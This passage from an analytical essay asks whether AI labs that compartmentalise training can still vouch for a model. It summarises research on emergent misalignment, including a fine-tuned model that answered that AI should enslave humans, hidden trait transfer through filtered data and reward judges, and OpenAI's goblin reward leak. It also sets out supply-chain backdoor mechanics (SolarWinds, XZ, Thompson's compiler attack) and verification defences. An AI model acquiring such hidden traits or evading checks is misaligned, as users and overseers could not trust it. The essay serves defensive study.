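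Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed how far the effects can spread in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was only code, with a security flaw that nothing pointed out. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

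The control experiments pose the biggest problem for checking data one file at a time. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This second control and the harmful dataset contained identical code, so a reviewer who examined only the code could not have told them apart.

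No lab would knowingly train an assistant to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it, but a badly written scoring program could easily encourage a model to cheat on its tasks. Betley and colleagues cite work in which the same misalignment appeared after a model learned to cheat. Later work has repeated the effect in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced it in Llama-3.3-70B with risky financial advice. Adjusting the model's activations toward honesty then only roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

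### Traits that no reader can find

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could see that something was wrong with the examples. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed that a trait can also pass from one model to another through examples that look harmless, which they call subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't in the right format and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

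Misalignment passed between models in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher model that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded responses that were wrong or showed any sign of misalignment.

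| Training data | Student or fine-tuned model | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 20% | 0% |
| Risky financial advice | Llama-3.3-70B | 40.7% | 0% |
| Filtered numbers from a misaligned teacher | GPT-4.1 | about 10% | about a tenth of that |
| Filtered mathematical reasoning from a misaligned teacher | GPT-4.1 | about 8% | under 1% |

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. In outline, suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small step d. The teacher's outputs on any input then change by roughly Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. Training the student to copy those outputs moves its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between the two steps is a positive multiple of dᵀJᵀJd, which equals |Jd|²,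 so it can't be negative. Unless it is exactly zero, which is rare, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs were about.

Reading the data more carefully doesn't seem to help. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model showed no increased preference for the animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference for dolphins passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference.

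Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. Cloud and colleagues found transfer only between models with the same starting point or closely matched ones, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between the OLMo and Qwen families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. But in October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported transfer without LoRA and between models with different architectures, mostly in very small models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Even if transfer happens only between closely matched models, it matters to a lab, because the model that generates its synthetic data may well be closely related to the one it is training.

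The experiment closest to a divided lab is in Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Many labs train a model, the student, by having it attempt the same task several times while a second model, the judge, scores the attempts. The training program then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. One team could easily build the judge and another run the training. Kim and Choi gave the judge a favourite animal and had the student write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The student received no text from the judge, which influenced it only through the scores.

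In 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, task and animals, the student's preference moved measurably toward the judge's animal. In the syllable task, the judge had slightly favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name, and in the number task it had favoured larger or smaller numbers. The shifts were small. A shift well within the observed range changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student's actual answers hardly changed. But Kim and Choi found that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could affect the student's answers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

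Better contracts may be possible. Using measurements taken before training, Kim and Choi could partly predict where a trait would transfer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identified and blocked subliminal transfer without harming performance on the task. A data team might one day guarantee that no model with a known bad trait wrote its data. But to make that promise, the team would need to know where the data came from and how the model that wrote it had performed in another team's tests.

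### How the goblins got out

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case with a harmless symptom. OpenAI had used a reward for playful, nerdy answers to train "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins, and the habit spread to answers where nobody had chosen that personality.

People noticed the model's verbal tics before any automatic measure detected them. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

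Staff and users saw a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked it to Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

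The program had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as creature words became more common in answers given with those instructions, they also increased by almost the same proportion in answers given without them. OpenAI suspects a loop in which the model's rewarded answers became examples for later training. Investigators found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

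A contract for the Nerdy reward would probably have specified a playful style when a user asked for one, and the reward produced that style. The contract would also have depended on the reward having no effect anywhere else, an assumption that was false and that nobody would have thought to write down.

Finding the cause took time and access to live traffic, the reward signals and the fine-tuning data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees noticed the same habit in that model, the company added an instruction to its coding prompt not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the prompt included the instruction twice. The prompt hid a fault that remained in the weights, so anyone who vouched for the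 weights alone would have been describing a model that mentioned goblins more often than its users saw.

### Four seconds

The same kind of failure had far worse consequences in the Boeing 737 MAX, a system that engineers had designed line by line. After crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. This group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

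Much of the review concerns MCAS, software that automatically moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to improve how the plane handled. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during test flights because the plane behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. Boeing analysed the safety of revision C of the software's requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The JATR found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C, because Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case.

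MCAS took readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The rules for a modified aircraft cover only changes and the areas they affect. They did not cover this sensor, because Boeing had not changed it from the previous 737 and the changes did not affect it. Yet both crashes appear to have involved an interaction between the sensor and MCAS. The JATR recommended that reviewers also examine unchanged areas that affect a change.

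Boeing's safety argument also assumed that a crew would recognise a fault within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would move it only a little over one degree before the crew corrected it. But the timing came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

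The FAA board that assesses what training pilots need could have questioned that assumption. But information about MCAS had disappeared from the draft crew manual during certification, so the board did not fully know what the system did. The people responsible for the pilots' side of the software's contract had not seen that contract, even though it relied on the pilots.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the JATR found that information about it was "so fragmented" and went to such disconnected groups that its implications were hard to recognise. Boeing's unit for approving work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The review's members believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch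 control.

That belief benefits from hindsight, but it is still strong evidence that every part can be approved separately without anyone assessing the function the parts make up. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019) reported that the review's chair, Christopher Hart, blamed poor communication and had found no evidence of a deliberate effort to mislead regulators. A compartmentalized lab would create the same fragmentation on purpose, to keep its work secret.

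### Forty-five pairs

A model might have ten components, each built in its own compartment: web data, synthetic data, the pretraining recipe, example conversations, human judgements, scoring programs, personality training, safety filters, the system prompt and the serving software. Any two might interact, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Someone confined to one compartment can't examine any of these pairs. If the teams sit in a circle and each also reads the work of the team on its left, they cover ten pairs and leave 35 unexamined.

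The 45 pairs are places to look for problems, and most are probably harmless. A lab could check them all without clearing anyone to see every component. It could sort the components into five groups of two and give each of ten reviewers a different combination of two groups. Each reviewer would see four components, and together they would cover all 45 pairs.

This is a reasonable compromise for a lab that can't accept a single integrator, although it means ten people each know 40% of the recipe. It also leaves gaps, because the reviewers would see only 40 of the 120 possible sets of three components in full. The danger in the 737 MAX came from the combination of a sensor, a program and the crew's reaction time. A reviewer who saw only the sensor and the program might have worried, but could have accepted the assurance that the pilots would cope.

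### Catching what nobody can explain

A defender of compartments can answer that testers don't need to understand an interaction to catch it. They can test the assembled model and stop the release if it misbehaves. Eight simple questions were enough to expose emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and a tester could have asked them without knowing anything about the insecure code. Likewise, users noticed ChatGPT's goblins without seeing a reward signal.

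Monitoring can also limit the damage from interactions that get past the tests. Rushby describes aircraft systems in which a very simple component monitors the main one and shuts it down if it detects a breach of safety. A model's safety filters can do a similar job. He adds that such measures make failures rarer or less severe but do not eliminate them.

This is a good answer for frequent, conspicuous faults. It is weaker for faults that appear only under particular conditions, because testers need to know how the lab trained the model to choose those conditions. Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers became more common when questions resembled the training data. Asking for answers formatted as Python code exposed the problem even in models that had seemed fine when asked normally. A tester who didn't know that the last stage of training had used code would have had little reason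 to try this. A narrow test can also miss related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when models were trained on data from teacher models with a favourite colour, a different but related preference sometimes grew more than the teacher's own.

Testing can miss rare faults, and deliberate backdoors are even harder to find. If testers run 30,000 representative conversations and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 failures daily.

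Tests on the whole model also come late. A failed test can stop a release, but it doesn't show which of ten teams should change its work. OpenAI detected its goblins twice before it traced them, and by then the next model had inherited them. An integration test can support signing off on the finished model even if nobody has seen every compartment, but when the test fails, somebody will probably have to look across compartments to find the cause.

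A lab could measure how much the missing knowledge hampers testers. It would build a set of test models and plant harmful interactions in some of them, such as those caused by a judge with a hidden preference or by synthetic data from a teacher with a bad trait. Every component would pass its own team's checks. One group of testers would get only the finished models, a second would also get summaries from each team, and a third could read several compartments. The lab would compare how many planted faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took to trace the cause. If the first group did about as well as the third, the case against compartments would be much weaker.

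The planted faults would be ones that somebody had already imagined, so the lab should also look for interactions nobody planned. It could train many small models, each with a standard or an altered version of each component. With ten components, estimating a baseline, ten separate effects and 45 pairwise effects would take at least 56 training runs, which is practical for small models but not for frontier ones. But emergent misalignment was nearly absent in the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested, so a clean result at small scale would be weak evidence about the model the lab wants to release. The lab's own incident records could fill some of the gap if they noted which components had combined to cause each past fault, who noticed it, and whose files that person had to open to find the cause.

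## What software supply-chain attacks and reproducible builds show

An attacker can tamper with a product as it passes from one team to the next, without corrupting any team's work. Attackers did this to the American company SolarWinds in 2020, and most of the people who worked on the product could still have described it honestly.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run but few people can follow. A build is the process of turning source code into a finished file, and it usually runs automatically on a dedicated server.

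### Clean source and a valid signature

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their computer networks. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* reports that the White House blamed Russian intelligence for the attack on SolarWinds, while Russia denied involvement. The attackers had been inside the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they slipped harmless test code into a release. In February 2020 they installed a program on the build server that investigators named SUNSPOT.

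CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, by one of the firms that investigated the attack, describes what the program did:

1. Every second, it checked whether the server had started to build Orion.
2. If so, it computed the hash of one source file and continued only if the file was the version the attackers expected. The wrong version could have made the build fail, and developers would have investigated.
3. It saved a copy of that file and put a version with a backdoor in its place. The added code switched off compiler warnings that might have attracted attention.
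4. The compiler read the altered file and produced a working copy of Orion with the backdoor inside.
5. When the build ended, SUNSPOT put the original file back.

SolarWinds later confirmed that the attackers had never modified its source repository, so anyone who checked the source code would have found nothing wrong. The company signed the tampered build, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported, and sent it to customers as a routine update. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, although SolarWinds estimates that the attackers used the backdoor against fewer than 100.

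Suppose SolarWinds had asked everyone involved to vouch for the release that spring, with the work divided as it is at many software companies.

| Who signs | What they could truthfully have said | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The repository contains the code we wrote and reviewed | The compiler had read a different file |
| Build engineers | The server ran our usual process on the approved code, without errors | Another program was running on the server |
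| Testers | Orion passed our tests | The backdoor could wait up to two weeks before doing anything |
| Release managers | This is the file our build server produced, and nobody has changed it since | The file was already bad when they signed it |

Nobody had signed a statement that this file came from this source code. The build engineers would probably have signed one in good faith, and it would have been false. In the terms used for AI models, SolarWinds could support the claim that these were the files it meant to release, but not the claim about the inputs and steps that produced them. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became chief executive just after the attack, told the US Senate that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate" (Ramakrishna (2021), in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*).

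Nothing in the public reports suggests that secrecy between teams caused the failure. An integrator who had read every line of Orion's source code would still have approved it. The useful check was to build Orion again on a clean server and compare the result with the released file, which requires no understanding of Orion. This supports the view that vouching doesn't depend on one person who understands everything.

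Investigators without that check struggled. NPR describes two early warnings. In July 2020 the founder of Volexity, a security firm, traced odd activity on a client's computers to a possible bad update from SolarWinds, but he thought he had too little evidence to report it. Later that year, Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion and worked with SolarWinds for three months without finding the cause. FireEye, another security firm, succeeded in December after discovering that intruders had stolen its hacking tools. Its staff translated Orion's machine code into a readable form and found the malicious part. They were outsiders with only the finished product, but they already knew that somebody had broken in and had good reason to suspect Orion.

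### Building everything in parallel

SolarWinds responded by running its builds in separate environments, three of which are described in its *Secure by Design* (2023). The standard environment builds the product and signs a record of each step. The validation environment, which has no internet connection, repeats the build. The third runs security scans. Before a release, the company compares results across environments to confirm that they are identical. It also destroys the machines after each task and recreates them for the next, to prevent an intruder from remaining on them.

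No one has access to all three environments. Developers control what they build but have "zero control over how those things are validated and secured." To repeat the 2020 attack, an attacker would have to make the same change in two places, using different credentials, without anyone noticing.

This arrangement compartmentalizes access, and it makes the product easier to vouch for because the environments do the same work and the company can compare their outputs. The compartments that worry critics of AI labs each hold a different part of the work, so there is nothing to compare their outputs with.

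The comparison isn't perfect. SolarWinds delivers its products as Microsoft installer files, which it can't build identically twice, so it compares the components inside them. The company also runs all the build environments and uses the same source code in each, so malicious code in the repository would end up in every build. Ramakrishna estimated that the changes to software development and related processes had raised the company's expenses by 10% to 15% (Fortune, 2021). He considered that well worth it, though he said so after the company had suffered one of the most damaging breaches in the industry's history.

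### The maintainer who attacked XZ Utils

The XZ Utils attack, which became public in March 2024, came from someone the project trusted. XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran the project as an unpaid hobby.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when the attacker, using the name Jia Tan, made a harmless first contribution. The second contribution fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, began to complain that the maintainer, Collin, was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work, and he gradually gave Tan more responsibility. By March 2023 Tan was building and publishing releases. As a co-maintainer, Tan could also add code without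 anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

Tan hid the backdoor in two places. Most of it went into the public repository in February 2024, disguised as compressed files for testing the software. Such files are supposed to look like gibberish, so reviewers had no reason to read them. Tan put the script that unpacked and activated the backdoor only in the release package, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions download and build from. These packages often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference between the two wasn't suspicious. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, says poor checking of those differences helped the attack succeed.

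The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ, but several Linux distributions had modified it so that it indirectly loaded part of XZ. On those systems, whoever held the attacker's key could run any command without logging in.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he says he was measuring tiny differences in the database's speed, with as little else as possible running on his computer, when he saw OpenSSH using processor time that it shouldn't have needed. He measured the login delay afterwards, and he calls it a myth that he first noticed a half-second delay when logging in. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed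 login took 0.3 seconds before the update and 0.8 seconds after it.

The investigation was difficult because the backdoor switched itself off in many situations where someone might study it. It also appeared in some of his rebuilds but not others. One strong clue was that the build produced the same component more than once, and the later version was about 50 kilobytes larger. Compilers normally give almost the same output each time, so he knew something was wrong. At first he suspected Debian, the Linux distribution he was using, because building from the public repository did not reproduce the problem. Then he found the altered release package. He posted a public warning on 29 March, about five weeks after Tan had published the first bad version and before most stable Linux systems had adopted it.

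### What XZ suggests about compartments

Freund worked on neither XZ nor OpenSSH. He could investigate a problem outside his own work because every relevant file was open to him, and he says his experience with several layers of software helped him see how they fitted together. At a strictly compartmentalized lab, an engineer in his position would have seen the wasted processor time but not the code that caused it, and would have had to report the problem to the component's owner.

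Some people did report a problem to the owner, but in effect they helped the attacker debug the backdoor. This is the best argument in the XZ case against relying on reports alone. In early March, the backdoor began to cause memory errors in XZ on Red Hat's Linux distributions. On 8 March Tan published a false fix, and a day later replaced the two disguised files with an improved backdoor that no longer caused the errors. An AI lab could have the same problem if the only person cleared to investigate a strange result is the person who produced it.

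The case also supports some kinds of division. Tan could add code, build the release and publish it, and Collin had arranged for bug reports to reach them both. Separation of duties would have put someone else in charge of at least the release. OpenSSH also had no real need for XZ. Developers of systemd, the software that linked the two, were already removing the connection, which would probably have defeated the attack on later versions. Isolating programs from one another limits the damage a bad one can do, and it doesn't hinder review, since reviewers can still read the code of each program.

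Freund's success shows that public access made it possible to discover the XZ backdoor, but not that access makes such discoveries likely. The malicious files had been public for weeks, and thousands of people could have examined them. In *A backdoor in xz*, Freund, posting as andresfreund (2024), wrote that the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences". Attacks that nobody found are missing from the record, so we can't tell how often openness works.

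### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Comparing a file with its source code assumes that the compiler is honest. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why that assumption is risky. Most compilers are written in the language that they translate, so developers use an existing version of a compiler to build the next one. Thompson described an attack that exploits this:

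1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker builds this compiler, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But when anyone uses the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source, the new one contains both changes. The backdoor can persist in every future version without appearing in any file a reviewer would read.

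Building the software twice on separate servers wouldn't reveal this attack, because both servers would use a descendant of the same bad compiler and produce the same bad file. This is another example of one fault defeating several safeguards at once.

The computer scientist David Wheeler published an answer in 2005, and proved in his 2009 dissertation that it works under stated conditions. He calls it diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the compiler under suspicion, s is its published source code, and T is a different compiler. Write X(s) for the program that compiler X produces from s. The check has three steps:

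1. Use T to compile s. Call the result B, so B = T(s).
2. Use B to compile s again. Call the result C, so C = B(s).
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B will usually contain different machine code, because different compilers translated them. But if A is clean, both are faithful translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and B(s) = A(s). A clean A built from its own source also reproduces itself, so A(s) = A, and therefore C = A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, C will be clean and won't match A.

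For example, suppose a clean compiler built from the source code s would have the hash 7f3a…, but the installed compiler has the hash c901… because of the backdoor. Compiling s with the installed compiler gives c901… again, so the installed compiler appears to match its source. Wheeler's method gives 7f3a…, which reveals the mismatch.

T only has to translate s correctly, without inserting the same trap as A. It can be slow or badly written, and can even contain other backdoors. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways, which is much harder than corrupting one. The method requires compilation to give the same output every time, and it doesn't help if the malicious code is in s.

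Another approach is to build the compiler up from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, describes how developers of the Guix package manager start with a 357-byte program. They use it to build a simple tool, use that to build a more complex one, and continue until they have a modern compiler.

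An AI lab that uses one model to write training data for the next has a worry similar to Thompson's about compilers. A second model from an unrelated family resembles T, the second compiler in Wheeler's test, but the comparison would require training to be repeatable, which is a separate problem.

### How builders get the same file

A reproducible build gives an identical file whenever anyone repeats it from the same source in the same environment. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. Many tools write the current time into the file, and a single changed timestamp gives two builds completely different hashes. Other tools include the name of the build folder, a random identifier, or a list of files in whatever order the computer returned them. Different versions of a compiler can also produce different machine code.

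Developers remove these differences one at a time. They take the date from the last change to the source code instead of the clock, sort lists of files, use a fixed folder name, and record the exact version of every tool. Independent builders can then each build the program and compare hashes.

Several contributors to Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network, independently build every release on their own computers, using Guix to reproduce the same set of tools. Each one computes the hashes of the resulting files, signs the list with a personal key, and adds the signature to a public collection. A user who downloads the program can check that its hash matches the list and that enough people they trust have signed the list. Windows and macOS also require a signature from the project, so the builders attach that signature to their own copies and confirm that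 the final files match too.

As in the five-person model, the protection depends on the builders being independent, and they could all still miss a fault in the source code or build instructions they share. But a single honest builder who gets a different hash can raise the alarm, and others can repeat the build instead of trusting that person's judgement. Approvals of a code change lack this safeguard, because an approver who misses a bad change leaves nothing for a third person to compare.

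Debian has applied the idea on a much larger scale. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work across Linux distributions, runs a service that tries to rebuild Debian's official packages. In May 2026, Debian's release team began blocking new packages that the service can't reproduce from entering "testing", the branch that becomes the next stable release. The team also blocks updates to packages already in testing if the new version is no longer reproducible. Gevers (2026) announced the change in *bits from the release team*, writing that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". In a follow-up, Gevers said that maintainers could ask for exceptions and that he hoped the number of exceptions would fall.

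Reproducible Builds tested the coming release, "forky", on ordinary PC processors and found that 36,485 packages (95.4%) built reproducibly. Another 1,256 (3.3%) built but gave different results, and most of the rest failed to build.

Those 1,256 packages are a weakness, because people get used to mismatches with innocent causes and could take an attacker's change for one more of them. The May rule also still allows old packages that have never been reproducible, since it targets new packages and existing ones whose reproducibility gets worse. Still, volunteers have made more than nine in ten packages reproducible across a large and varied collection of software. A lab with billions of dollars would find it hard to argue that doing the same for its own serving software is impractical.

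### When the file matches dishonest source

A successful rebuild shows that the file matches the source, but it gives no evidence that the source is free of malicious code. XZ, for example, was reproducible, so anyone who rebuilt it from Tan's release package in the same environment as a Debian builder would have obtained the same file, including the backdoor.

Malka therefore proposes building XZ twice, once from the release package and once from a snapshot of the public repository, and comparing the results. If the extra files in the package are harmless, the results should be identical. Comparing the source files directly would raise too many false alarms, because packages legitimately contain files that the repository doesn't.

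The proposal is sensible, but it might have missed this backdoor on NixOS, the Linux distribution Malka uses as an example. According to Freund's analysis, the malicious script ran only when it detected signs of a build for Debian or for distributions that use Red Hat's package format, so on NixOS both starting points might have given the same clean result. To catch the backdoor, someone would have had to run the comparison in the environment that the attacker was targeting. An attacker could also have put everything in the repository, and then both builds would have been identical and bad. One commenter, mdeslaur (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, doubted that anyone would have noticed the code there, and thought the mismatch had made the backdoor easier to spot. Another replied that Tan presumably hid the script in the package because a change to the repository would have been more visible.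 Both could be right if Tan misjudged the risk.

In July 2025, someone used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the public source repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the company's automated process then included the code in release 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The code failed to run because of a syntax error. Reproducible builds would not have helped, because a second builder working from the same source would have produced the same file. Requiring another person to approve every change to the repository might have stopped the attack.

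In August, attackers stole a publishing credential for Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript software. According to the maintainers' advisory, the attackers used it to publish versions containing code that searched developers' computers for passwords and keys. The malware also tried to get AI coding assistants installed on those computers, including Anthropic's Claude Code, to help with the search. The malicious code wasn't part of the project's normal source, so in this case rebuilding the packages from that source would have shown that the published versions didn't match. This would have protected users only if they, or the site that distributed the packages, had checked before the packages were installed.

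Different parts of an AI release need different checks. The system prompt is a text file, so a hash and a careful reader are enough. The serving software and the code that runs the safety filters are ordinary programs, and a lab could build them on two separately controlled systems and compare hashes of the results. A signatory could then truthfully say that both systems produced this exact file from an identified version of the source code. The person who compares the hashes doesn't need clearance to read that code.

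The second system makes the source code harder to keep secret because it needs its own copy, although it can be cut off from the internet and open to very few staff. Unlike Bitcoin's users, outsiders can't rebuild the program themselves, because its source code is secret. They have to rely on the lab's own comparison or on an auditor whom the lab allows to repeat it.

A lab could test its comparison with little effort. Without warning the release team, a security team could swap a harmless file into a build on one of the two systems, much as SUNSPOT swapped in a malicious one. If the release still goes ahead, the lab's signature doesn't show that a build is free of tampering, just as SolarWinds' signature didn't in 2020.

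## Can a training run be recorded and checked without revealing it?

A lab can check its serving software by building it twice and comparing the results, but a model's weights are harder to check this way. A training run can occupy thousands of chips for months and is difficult to repeat exactly, and a checker would need the data and recipe that the compartments are meant to hide. For a partial check, each team can sign a statement of what it received and what it produced, and the lab can then test whether some of those statements are true.

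### Signing for each step

Software developers already have tools for this. The in-toto project provides a standard format for attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was made. Sigstore handles the signatures, tying each one to the login of a person or machine and recording it in a public log that nobody can edit without being noticed. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far a user can rely on the result. Its lowest build level requires only that a record exist, while the highest requires the build system to generate and sign the record itself, using a key that is out of reach of the developers whose work the record describes.

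The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has extended signing to AI models. Its software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list, so a user can check that the weights they downloaded are the ones the publisher signed. The signature supports the claim that these are the files the lab meant to release, but it doesn't show how they were produced. A secretive lab would also want a private version of Sigstore's log, because entries in the public one show who signed something and when.

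Tan and colleagues combine these tools for training. Their training record includes the datasets, code and settings, how the run sampled the data, when it started and ended, and a hash of its logs. Each entry is an in-toto statement with a Sigstore signature. A program at the entrance to each trusted system then admits each file, blocks it, or quarantines it with a note of what is missing. Inside a lab, such a gate could stop the pretraining cluster from loading any dataset without a signed record of its origin. What happened with Grok's prompt is a reason to have software enforce such a rule.

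The records have to exist before anyone can sign them. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) say in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that developers still make little use of provenance tools because recording slows their systems down, takes extra work and brings no obvious short-term benefit. People often prepare data with a string of one-off commands and later can't say exactly what they did. A team that works this way can honestly sign for its output but not for the steps that produced it.

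### Three compartments and a release officer

Suppose three teams work in separate compartments, and a release officer isn't cleared for any of them. Each team signs a record containing the hashes of its inputs and output. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Compartment | Inputs it signs for | Output it signs for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw text 1a9e; filtering program 70c2 | Training dataset b4d8 |
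| Pretraining | Training dataset b4d8; training program 3f61 | Base model e027 |
| Post-training | Base model e027; example conversations 95ab; scoring program c81d | Final model 6d3c |

The officer makes four checks:

1. Each signature is valid and comes from a key that the lab has authorised for that step.
2. The dataset that the data team produced has the same hash as the one the pretraining team used.
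3. The base model that the pretraining team produced has the same hash as the one the post-training team used.
4. The file about to go to users has the hash 6d3c.

If all four succeed, the chain is unbroken, and the officer has learned nothing useful about the filters, the recipe or the conversations. If an intruder replaces the dataset on the server where one team leaves it for the next, the training program hashes what it loads and records 52f7 instead of b4d8. The officer can then stop the release without knowing what changed. This works only if the program hashes the data as it reads them. If it hashed a clean copy in the archive and then read a different file, the hashes would still match, and the lab would repeat SolarWinds' mistake.

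The chain is also incomplete, because only two of the seven inputs in the table, b4d8 and e027, have a signed origin. The officer should ask for signed origins for the other five, especially if another model wrote the example conversations or scored the answers. Such a model can pass traits to the one in training without leaving any sign that a person reading the data could find. If the records list as inputs all the models that wrote data or judged answers, the officer can check whether any of them has a known fault, again without reading any data. The officer would learn how the stages fit together, which is somewhat sensitive, but much less so than the recipe.

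An unbroken chain is strong evidence that these are the files the lab meant to release. It is weaker evidence about the inputs and steps, because it shows only that the teams' accounts agree. A dishonest engineer in post-training could sign for the conversations in 95ab, train on those plus a few hundred others, and sign for the result, and every hash would still match. The chain is even weaker evidence that nobody inserted a backdoor or that the model behaves safely. The lab has to run a step again to find out whether the team's account of it is true.

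### Why two honest runs differ

Repeating a training run normally gives different weights, even with the same data, program and settings, mainly because of rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

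Training requires adding up huge quantities of numbers, and the software splits this work across many chips. The order of addition can depend on how many chips there are and which part finishes first, and a different order can change how the result is rounded. The next step then starts from slightly different weights, and these tiny differences build up. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small can produce meaningfully different models. A hash can show that two files differ, but not whether rounding or sabotage caused the difference.

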